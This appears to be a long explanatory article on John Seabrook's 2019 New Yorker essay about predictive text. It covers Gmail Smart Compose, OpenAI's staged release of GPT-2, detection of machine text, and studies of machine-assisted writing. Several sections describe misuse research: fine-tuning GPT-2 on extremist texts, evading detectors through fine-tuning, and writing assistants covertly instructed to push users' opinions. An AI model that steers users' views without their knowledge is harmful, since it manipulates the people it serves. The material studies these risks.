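# John Seabrook's "The Next Word" on GPT-2 and machine-written prose

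## John Seabrook, his 2019 article and the predictive text in Gmail

"The Next Word" is an article by the American journalist John Seabrook about predictive text, software that suggests the words a person may be about to type. The New Yorker printed it in the issue of 14 October 2019. It was online by 8 October, when MetaFilter's *The Quality of Mercy Is Not Strnen* (2019), a discussion thread about it, opened. The article's subtitle is a question about where predictive text will take us. Phone keyboards already had predictive text by default in 2019, and Gmail had a more ambitious form called Smart Compose, introduced in 2018, which offers endings to sentences while people type them. Seabrook wrote about Smart Compose and about GPT-2, a far larger program that the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI was then releasing only in part because it feared misuse.

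Seabrook has been a staff writer at the magazine for over thirty years. His books include *Deeper* (1997), about two years online in the early days of the web, *Nobrow* (2000), about marketing and culture, and *The Song Machine* (2015), about the business of making pop hits. He has also reported on strawberry-picking robots and on A.I. in the record industry. Much of the article concerns how predictive text might affect his livelihood as a writer.

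The details here come from published accounts of the article. Ferrari (2019) summarized it in *Predictive text AI* for the language-services company cApStAn, and Simanaitis (2019) did so in *MACHINE LEARN THE NEW YORKER?* on a personal blog. Besides the two programs, Seabrook discussed the energy used to train large models, the chance that a few corporations will collect most of the rewards, and a version of GPT-2 trained on the magazine's own archive. He also imagined a machine author that could write in any style and leave human writers without readers. In the online version, readers could click at intervals to see how a machine would have continued Seabrook's text.

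### How next-word prediction works

Smart Compose and GPT-2 are both language models. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, given the words before it. After "I look forward to" it might give 0.4 to "seeing", 0.2 to "hearing" and tiny amounts to thousands of other words. Multiplying such figures, one for each word, gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

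The vertical bar means "given". The equation holds exactly for any sequence of events, and all the difficulty is in estimating its factors. For a long time, engineers estimated them by counting how often each word followed the previous two or three. Counting works surprisingly well over short stretches but fails when the next word depends on text further back. Neural networks can use much more of the preceding text.

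A neural network computes its probabilities using parameters, which are numbers set during training. The program takes a passage that a person wrote, computes probabilities for each next word, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to that word, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the correct next words. The largest version of GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters.

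Fine-tuning, which produced the New Yorker version of GPT-2, is a second round of training on a narrower set of texts. It uses the same procedure but starts from the parameters the first round produced, so the model keeps its general command of English while its style or skills shift toward the new material.

A trained model gives only probabilities for the next word, so a separate rule has to choose the word. One rule is to draw a word at random in proportion to its probability, add it to the text and repeat. Engineers usually adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to one. For example, if three candidate words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the output more predictable. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47,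 0.33 and 0.19, which makes the output more varied.

Variety is useful in a program that writes stories, but in an e-mail program the useful suggestion is the one the writer was going to type anyway. Longer suggestions are less likely to be entirely right, and a single wrong word means the writer must stop to fix it. If each word has a 0.9 probability of being right when the earlier ones are right, a five-word suggestion is entirely right 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and a ten-word suggestion only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

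### Inside Smart Compose

In *Gmail Smart Compose* (2019), Chen, Lee and colleagues at Google described the system. They built it from Gmail users' messages, about 8 billion in English after cleaning, and set aside a fifth for testing. The cleaning removed greetings and sign-offs and replaced personal names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. No one on the project could look at the underlying messages.

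Gmail sends a request to a server with each keystroke. The model there receives the text typed so far, the subject line, the previous message if the e-mail is a reply, the date and time, and the writer's locale, which helps it choose between spellings such as "behavior" and "behaviour". It then uses a method called beam search to find a good continuation. The program keeps a short list of candidate phrases, extends each with its most probable next words, keeps only the best results, and repeats until the phrases reach a full stop or a maximum length. If the writer has stopped in the middle of a word, the search begins with words that fit the letters already typed. Gmail displays only the top candidate, and only if its score passes a threshold. Nine in ten requests must finish the round trip in less than 60 milliseconds, because a slower suggestion no longer feels instantaneous.

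The threshold matters because a system that made a suggestion at every word would mostly be wrong. One of the smaller models in the paper had an average penalty of 3.26 per word on test messages. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is customary, the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely words. Gmail therefore shows nothing until the writer reaches one of the stock phrases common in e-mail.

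Even among the suggestions that pass the threshold, accuracy drops quickly with length. Chen and colleagues counted how often a suggested phrase matched exactly what the writer went on to type:

| Words in the suggestion | If each word were right 90% of the time | Small recurrent model | Large Transformer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 81% | 52% | 53% |
| 3 | 73% | 40% | 48% |
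| 5 | 59% | 32% | 44% |

The real figures fall faster than simple arithmetic would suggest, with the steepest drop between one word and two. The Transformer, the type of network that GPT-2 also uses, did better on long phrases but took more than twice as long per word as a recurrent network of similar size. Since most suggestions are short, the gain over all lengths was slight, and the design was chosen for speed.

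Google later added a small personal model for each user, which counts word sequences in that user's sent mail. The final probability is a weighted average, α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global), and α = 0.4 gave the best results. For one test account, the global model completed "Will this work for sm" as "small group?", while the blend gave "smartcompose?". After launch, users accepted suggestions about 6% more often in relative terms.

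Ferrari, citing Seabrook, reports that one press of the Tab key can save as many as twenty keystrokes and that the feature saves 2 billion keystrokes a week in all. Chen and colleagues give a lower weekly figure, over one billion characters, perhaps because they wrote some months earlier. Divided among Gmail's 1.5 billion users, even the larger total comes to fewer than one and a half keystrokes per user per week.

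### "Proud of you"

In the article's best-known moment, Seabrook was writing an e-mail to his son. He had typed "I am p", meaning to write "pleased", when Gmail suggested "proud of you" in gray text. He reflected that he did not say this often enough, pressed Tab, and felt a prickling at the back of his neck. He found it "creepy" that "the machine was more thoughtful than I was."

Seabrook supposed that the phrase must be what "most fathers in my state say to their sons". The system that Chen and colleagues describe has no such information, since it has no field for fatherhood and learned from messages with the greetings removed. The subject line or an earlier message could have contained a hint, but the system could also have chosen "proud of you" because beam search compares phrases, and "proud" leads into a stock phrase in a way that "pleased" does not. In an invented example, "pleased"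 might have a probability of 0.35 after "I am p", followed by "to" at 0.6 and "hear" at 0.2, while "proud" has only 0.25, followed by "of" at 0.95 and "you" at 0.8. "Pleased to hear" then comes to 0.04 and "proud of you" to 0.19. The system would therefore prefer "proud of you" without any information about a son, even though "proud" is the less likely first word.

Several readers on MetaFilter made a related objection. One argued that the fluency of such programs has more to do with language than with the programs, since models that do little more than count word pairs and triples already reproduce a good deal of it. Another pointed out that the words come from people, which makes the software "something like a cliche generator". A third reader, whose comment bears most on Seabrook's own worry, thought that automatic composition makes it harder for people to hear what they themselves need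 to express.

That last objection holds even if the suggestions are only the product of arithmetic, because a suggestion can displace a person's own words without any thought behind it. People can test whether this happens.

### Suggestions and the wording of a text

A few months after the article, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) published an early controlled test in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*. They had 109 people write 1,308 captions for twelve photographs on a touchscreen keyboard. For a third of the captions the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for a third it showed none, and for a third it showed them only when the model's confidence was high. The researchers counted the words in each caption that the model would not have suggested, whether or not suggestions had been visible.

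Captions written without suggestions had 6.7 such words on average. Captions written with suggestions always visible had 5.5 and were slightly shorter. People wrote "man" where they might have written "hitter" or "baseball player", and they seem to have used fewer color words. Hiding low-confidence suggestions, as Gmail does, raised the count only to 5.8. However, suggestions reduced typing errors and sped up all but the fastest typists, and participants much preferred having them. Arnold and colleagues warned against applying these numbers to commercial products. Their keyboard also prompted people who ignored the suggestions during practice to try again using them.

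Gmail offered Seabrook a phrase, "proud of you", rather than the single words suggested on a phone. In a 2020 Harvard dissertation, Arnold found that suggested phrases made writing even more predictable than single-word suggestions did, and that phrases with a positive slant led people to write more positive things. The finding about positive phrases is the closest to Seabrook's e-mail. A tool that favors warm stock phrases will tend to produce warmer letters, and recipients will then learn a little less about the sender from that warmth.

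It also matters whose stock phrases the tool has learned. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The suggestions closely resembled Gmail's, appearing as gray text of up to ten words that the writer could accept with Tab. Everyone wrote about their favorite food, public figure and festival, and then wrote an e-mail asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

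Participants accepted only 12.3% of the suggestions they saw, but accepted text made up about half of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. The suggestions cut writing time by roughly a third in both countries. They also raised the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical, and most of the change was in the Indian essays. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Indians who wrote about Diwali with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets and family gatherings, while those who wrote without them described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps.

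The similarity test looks more certain than it is, because it treats thousands of pairs of essays as independent when each essay belongs to dozens of pairs. Agarwal and colleagues ran a separate, more persuasive check, training a simple classifier to tell Indian from American authors. On the e-mails to the boss, where no festival or dish could reveal the writer's nationality, the classifier was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% of the time with them. That comparison uses only about 120 e-mails, but the drop is large.

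The newest work supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) compared texts that 47 people wrote with and without seeing an A.I. answer. After seeing one, they wrote texts closer to it in vocabulary, sentence structure and, above all, the sentiment attached to particular aspects of the topic. Their texts were also closer to it in overall meaning, though not by enough to rule out chance. Of the four results, only the one for sentiment would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The effect came mainly from an analytical task in which the A.I. gave a complete answer. It was weaker in a creative task, where people got only a scaffold to build on.

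### Suggestions and the writer's views

Seabrook accepted a suggestion whose sentiment he agreed with. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of suggestions that favor one side of an issue. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the others had an assistant running on GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, at a temperature of 0.85. Without telling the participants, the researchers inserted an instruction before each participant's text that made the model argue for or against social media. They had also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models did not express the intended opinion consistently.

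Five hundred independent judges rated the participants' sentences. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and an assistant that opposed it had an equally strong effect in the other direction. Laziness explains part of this, since those who finished fastest shifted most toward the assistant's view. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences shifted too, and participants took only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the model. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favorable assistant called social media good for society, against 35% of the control group. Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10% found its suggestions unbalanced when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed.

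The shift in the survey is small by the usual statistical standards, and Jakesch and colleagues measured it within minutes, so it may have faded by the next day. But the effect appeared again in a larger test. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in Science Advances in 2026, covers two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. After participants wrote about important public issues with a biased assistant, their attitudes moved toward its position. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the control group showed no such movement and that warning people about the bias did not protect them.

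*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how a few gray words can influence what people write. The researchers showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions, asked what they had thought at each suggestion, and then looked for the same patterns in the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often saw a suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to say. They stopped composing and started judging whether they agreed with the suggestion, and if they did, they built on it. Topics that the assistant raised tended to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had accepted directly. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always have changed the text.

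Seabrook went through the same steps when he wrote his e-mail. He had a word ready, saw another, found that he agreed with it and pressed Tab. Unlike most of these participants, he noticed the influence. Bhat and colleagues used an assistant with a fixed opinion to make its influence easy to see, so the effect is probably weaker in ordinary e-mail.

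## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

When "The Next Word" appeared in October 2019, anyone could download a version of GPT-2 about half the size of the full model. OpenAI had announced the full model on 14 February in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it called the quality of the output unprecedented. It did not publish the full model, the training data or the training code, but it gave researchers a technical paper and a much smaller version to experiment with.

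In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss the decision again in six months, and it did not yet call its approach a staged release. In May it announced that it would publish larger versions one at a time and study the effects of each before releasing the next. MIT Technology Review described this in August as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | What else OpenAI published |
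|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of a report on the release, template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report, software for detecting GPT-2's output |

OpenAI at first listed the three smaller versions as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and its original announcement still has those figures. While the larger versions were private, OpenAI gave access to them to research partners at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin.

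### The misuses OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI thought people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. People were already doing all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a language model would make it much cheaper.

According to accounts of his article, Seabrook had a different fear, that a machine author would leave human writers without readers. This would not require anyone to misuse the machine, and OpenAI's list contained nothing like it.

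In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues sorted possible misusers of language models by skill. The least skilled were curious or ideologically motivated people with few resources. The middle group were programmers who could build a working product, such as a tool for web spam. The most skilled were well-funded groups with long-term agendas, often working for governments. OpenAI could observe the first two groups on public forums but had little hope of monitoring the third.

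### Credibility

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers would believe GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. For each of three model sizes, they generated 20 continuations and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found the stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% for the two larger ones, which was statistically similar to the rating for real Times articles. The gap was wider in an earlier result that OpenAI cited in August, where 72% of one group judged the generated articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones.

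Picking the best outputs by hand makes a model look better than it is, although a real propagandist could do the same. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in which a script removed texts with common flaws and nobody hand-picked from the rest. On a ten-point credibility scale, the three models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. Many participants noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

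The last step up in size had added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before it, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full model. The reasoning is sound in that withholding the largest version protects few people once a nearly equal one is public, but it depends on OpenAI's own decision in August to publish the 774-million-parameter model. A developer that compares each model only with its last release can justify a long series of small increases in risk.

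### Detection

OpenAI's best detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model designed for analyzing text rather than generating it. It classified about 95% of test passages correctly when half of them came from GPT-2 and half from the web. That accuracy is much less useful on a real platform, where most posts come from people. Suppose that GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text. The probability that a flagged post really came from the machine is then

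P(machine | flagged) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

About five in six flagged texts would be the work of human writers. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine flags in ten would be correct, which helps explain why OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

Short texts were even harder to detect. Detection accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Abusers could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. In one of OpenAI's tests, fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews reduced accuracy to 76%.

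Human readers were worse than software at recognizing machine text. In one study that Solaiman and colleagues reviewed, untrained people recognized it 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 72% of the time with a tool that highlighted improbable words. In another, people had the most trouble with texts generated by drawing each word only from the most probable options, while OpenAI's software caught such texts relatively easily. This is probably because the method removes the odd word choices a reader would notice but leaves a shortage of rare words that a program can measure.

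Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and found that it soon produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector caught only a small percentage of these outputs, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing. Such a detector is of little use for judging a single post, but it can expose a network of accounts, because even one or two flags in a hundred posts would be suspicious.

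### Observed abuse

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2 after the February headlines, but the talk had declined by mid-May, and the participants showed little understanding of the technology. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of spam and phishing but no sign that anyone was writing code for either.

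This is weak evidence about the most capable abusers, since a government team has no reason to plan its work on a public forum. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. They also expected the danger to grow once an easy public interface let people without technical skills generate text in bulk. OpenAI opened such an interface for GPT-3 in 2020. Since 2024 it has regularly reported banning accounts that used its newer models for covert political campaigns and scams. The February list was a reasonable forecast of what people would try with language models, even though OpenAI saw almost none of it with GPT-2.

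### Why OpenAI published the full model

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built a replica but decided not to publish it after talking with other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published theirs in August. They had trained it with student research credits on Google's cloud, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) recounts in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer stop someone motivated to misuse the model.

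The Brown students argued that publishing such a model is the best defense against it, because people can adapt the model to recognize machine-written text. OpenAI's tests only partly supported this argument. A detector based on RoBERTa was consistently more accurate than one of the same size based on GPT-2, so defenders needed examples of GPT-2's output but not the model itself. OpenAI had already published about 250,000 examples for each model and setting in May.

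The availability of replicas was a stronger reason for release. OpenAI also cited beneficial uses, including tools that complete code and correct grammar, and wanted to give other developers an example of a completed staged release. Larger language models from other groups were already public by November, so the final stage changed less than the earlier ones.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many machine-learning researchers thought that OpenAI was seeking attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the partial release an irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity stunt. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) explains the theory behind the charge, which is that news outlets cover research more eagerly if they can present it as dangerous. OpenAI had let journalists try a model that it was withholding from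 the public.

OpenAI clearly wanted coverage, but the journalists' access does not settle its motive, because a laboratory that sincerely hoped to start a debate about risky research would have wanted coverage too. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, OpenAI said it was trying to establish a norm under which researchers continue potentially dangerous work but keep some of the results in the laboratory. Axios knew of no earlier case in which a major research group had kept A.I. work secret for safety reasons.

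GPT-2's test scores are hard to reconcile with another claim some critics made, that it was no more dangerous than language models already publicly available. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* cites a test called LAMBADA, in which a program has to predict a word from the broad context of a passage. The best earlier program's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 99 equally likely words. The figure was 8.6 for GPT-2 and is one or two for people.

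The complaint about scientific openness was stronger. OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research, and Mitchell pointed out that nobody outside the company could verify the published results without the model and its data.

### Would absurdities give the fakes away?

Mitchell tried the 774-million-parameter version. She typed the false statement that vaccines have been shown to cause autism, and the program continued with a fluent passage about brain damage and infant deaths. The passage ended with links to two real scientific papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism. Mitchell wrote that she began to see why OpenAI had hesitated. But she had needed several attempts to get a coherent text, and the one she kept also included the contradictory claim that vaccines may not cause autism.

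The linguist Mark Liberman doubted that such texts would make effective fakes. *GPT-2 sure demos impressively* (2019) quotes his response to Seabrook's article, posted on the blog Language Log, in which he suspected that malicious fakes would routinely contain "world modelling failures", meaning fluent text that describes something impossible or absurd. OpenAI had used the term in February, giving the example of fires burning under water. Liberman thought this weakness undermined OpenAI's stated reason for withholding the model.

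Liberman was right about the weakness. GPT-2 answered about 70% of questions correctly on a standard test of common sense, in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. When researchers at the Allen Institute for A.I. removed questions whose word associations gave away the answer, its score fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. But his conclusion also requires readers to notice the absurdities and distrust the text because of them, and the Cornell participants often noticed errors and believed the story anyway. A propagandist can also discard the worst outputs, as Mitchell did. Liberman's argument is strongest for long texts that nobody checks before publication, and it weakens as models improve.

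*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued for releasing GPT-2 on grounds that did not depend on the model's weaknesses. It argued that faked photographs would have been superb propaganda a century ago, when most people trusted photographs completely, but are now mostly good for pranks because everyone knows about Photoshop. According to the essay, readers will learn to distrust text in the same way, and the sooner they see what the software can do, the better.

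OpenAI also expected readers to become more skeptical, and argued that a gradual release would give them time to adjust. The disagreement was therefore largely about how fast to release the model. Neither side had much of an answer to the problem that generally distrustful readers would doubt honest writers as well as fakes.

### A norm for later models

People who worked on policy reacted more warmly. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, many of them welcomed an effort to develop norms for publishing potentially harmful research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. OpenAI had made a similar argument in February, when it said it was not sure the decision was right but expected the field to need such norms eventually.

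This defense depends on later models being more dangerous than GPT-2, which need not have been dangerous itself. It treats the nine-month delay as a rehearsal with little downside, but a warning that looks exaggerated can make people less inclined to believe the next one.

Some other developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute and the University of Washington released their news-writing model GROVER in stages. The start-up AI21 limited its public demonstration to a model no larger than the versions of GPT-2 and GROVER already available. But a staged release works only if the developer controls the later stages. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service, intending to publish the model's parameters afterward. Someone leaked them 12 days later, according to Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Once many people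 have copied a model's parameters, the developer can't recall them or block abusive users, as it could if the model were available only through an online service.

### Limited release in 2026

The recent disputes concern hacking more than fake text. In April 2026 the A.I. company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at cybersecurity. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to the most capable models. An earlier draft had set the access period at 90 days before release. After technology leaders objected, the final version reduced it to 30, as Lawfare reported. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory license.

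Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The controls barred foreigners from using the models, and Anthropic took both offline until 1 July.

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), it said the government had requested this limited release. It objected to making such a process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people, including those who defend computer systems. The Brown students had made much the same argument against OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after the Commerce Department's Center for A.I. Standards and Innovation had tested it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the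 administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that companies alone decide when to release their models.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the program is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this reading, and OpenAI said it would have preferred a normal launch. A source gave Axios a less political explanation, saying the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

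Outsiders have less information than they had in 2019, when OpenAI published its credibility surveys, detection results and reasons for each stage. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August 2026 without making it public. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments.

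## The GPT-2 model trained on The New Yorker

While OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Seabrook experimented with a version trained on his own magazine. According to ArtsJournal's *A.I. Software Is Learning To Write Prose* (2019), he and a computer scientist trained the program on The New Yorker's entire nonfiction archive. They gave it the opening of a real New Yorker article and had it write the rest. Ferrari adds that they used the archive only for this experiment.

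Given a couple of sentences to set the theme and tone, the model could produce whole paragraphs. The output picked up some of the prompt's style, and Seabrook thought that parts of it sounded right. But it mixed fact with fiction and lacked the common sense by which a writer knows that an overcoat isn't shaped like the body of a ship. He wrote that it read "as though the writer had fallen asleep and was dreaming".

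Fine-tuning helps explain why the model picked up the magazine's style and also invented quotations. The rhythms and conventions of magazine prose recur throughout the archive, so a model learning to predict the next word picks them up quickly. But the training doesn't mark which sentences are true, and an invented quotation can be as probable as a real one.

Seabrook's excitement turned to queasiness. He had lived by the rules of grammar and usage, and it hurt to see them "mastered by an idiot savant that used math for words". He imagined a later version that could also reason about causes and tell truth from fiction. This "Joycean superauthor" would write suspense novels and deeply researched biographies in any style, and people would stop writing, or at least publishing, because the machines had captivated all the readers. When he gave GPT-2 his paragraph describing this future as a prompt,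 it continued, "In a way, the humans would be making progress."

The line is funny partly because it reads as if somebody meant it. Dan Cohen, a university library director, discussed this effect in his newsletter a month later. In *GPT-2 and You* (2019), he gave the full model the first two sentences of *Sense and Sensibility*. It continued with a family that had no money but excellent credit, and four children, two of them named John. Cohen thought Jane Austen would have enjoyed writing about the two Johns. He argued that readers fill the gaps in any text from their own experience, so GPT-2's apparent successes reveal a good deal about how people read.

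### Evaluation by demonstration

Liberman, the linguist who doubted that GPT-2 would make effective fakes, objected to the experiment. *GPT-2 sure demos impressively* quotes him as saying that Seabrook had relied on "evaluation by demonstration", a method A.I. researchers had learned to distrust 40 or 50 years earlier. Liberman cited a 1969 paper in which John Pierce warned that speech recognition was prone to glamor and self-deceit. People tend to generalize too far from what a machine does and credit it with human qualities. Anyone who wants to show how good a system is will also keep the successes and throw away the failures. Liberman said he would be surprised if Seabrook hadn't done a bit of this when preparing the machine-written passages in the online article.

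Even mild selection has a large effect. If only one passage in five is good, someone who generates ten and prints the best has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 chance of printing a good one. The Economist published an interview with GPT-2 in December 2019. For each answer it printed, it left out four that were less coherent or less funny, according to *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a 2020 essay in The Gradient by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

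A controlled version of Seabrook's experiment would start with articles chosen at random and kept out of the training archive, because a model can repeat passages from its training data. The experimenter would decide in advance how many continuations to generate and which ones to use. Professional writers would continue the same openings, and readers would compare the results without knowing who or what had written them.

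### Blind comparisons with professional writers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used a similar design with much stronger models. They paid 28 writers from leading American graduate programs in creative writing $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words, written in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. The instructions for each excerpt included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of its intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions.

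The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the e-books, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained the model to turn each description back into the author's words. The training data left out the original passages the test was based on.

Readers saw a human excerpt and a machine excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In separate trials they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers served as expert judges but never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. Together they made 10,920 choices.

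| How often readers chose the machine's text | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted models, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, better written | 58% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results mainly as odds ratios, which make the differences look bigger. Their ratio for the experts' judgments of style after fine-tuning is 8.16. It compares the odds of choosing the machine's text with the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds:

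OR = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the probability of choosing the machine's text, and a ratio of 8.16 corresponds to p ≈ 0.74. The table's percentages for the prompted models come from applying this formula to the published ratios.

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict, apparently in part because it removed clichés. Pangram, a program that detects machine writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Authors with more published work were not easier to imitate. The median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words was $81, whereas the writers would have earned $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 does not include the work of shaping the raw text into a book.

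Some features of the design favored the models. The instructions specified what happened in each passage, so the models didn't have to make the kind of decision that had produced Seabrook's ship-shaped overcoat. The human writers were imitating other people instead of using their own voices. The fine-tuned results also rest on only 30 machine-written excerpts, one per author, and none was long enough to need a plot. Even so, the experiment is far stronger evidence than a demonstration, and it answers Liberman's complaint about selection.

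General readers rarely agreed with one another about quality. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.12 for the fine-tuned texts, while the experts scored 0.67. General readers preferred the machine's writing on average, but their low agreement means that individual tastes varied widely.

In a much larger but less careful test, a 2026 New York Times quiz taken by more than 86,000 people, 54% preferred the machine's passages, Chakrabarty and colleagues report. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post by a reader who preferred the human writer three times out of five, points out that Claude had both chosen the human samples and written the competing versions. The blogger thought some of the human samples were not especially good and readers of modern American poetry would probably recognize one of them at once.

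The journalist Max Read objects more generally to such tests. People prefer excerpts labelled as human, even when a machine wrote them. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read suggests that readers in blind tests first guess which text is human and then prefer that one. He cites a 2024 study of poetry by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which participants identified the author correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They could partly tell the two kinds apart, but they mistook the simpler machine poems for human work and the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. Read also notes that companies train chatbots by having people choose the better of two answers, so these quizzes resemble the models' training.

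Before fine-tuning, the experts tended to reject the texts that Pangram flagged most strongly, which fits Read's theory. But they may have disliked clichés no matter who wrote them. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking each reader to guess the author as well as pick a favorite.

Seabrook's superauthor would also have to keep its readers after they learned it was a machine. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test texts labeled as machine-written. They suggest that such labels might reduce demand for machine-written books, but that low prices could sustain it anyway.

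### Writers and publishers respond

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports how 21 of the expert writers reacted when they learned that they had preferred machine-written excerpts. Many no longer trusted their ability to recognize good human writing, and some began to doubt their professional judgment. Several decided that the value of writing must lie in its process and intention rather than the quality of the result. They wanted creative-writing programs to encourage unusual styles and publishers to disclose the use of A.I. These writers had chosen the machine's prose on its merits, whereas the prose that made Seabrook queasy was still full of absurdities.

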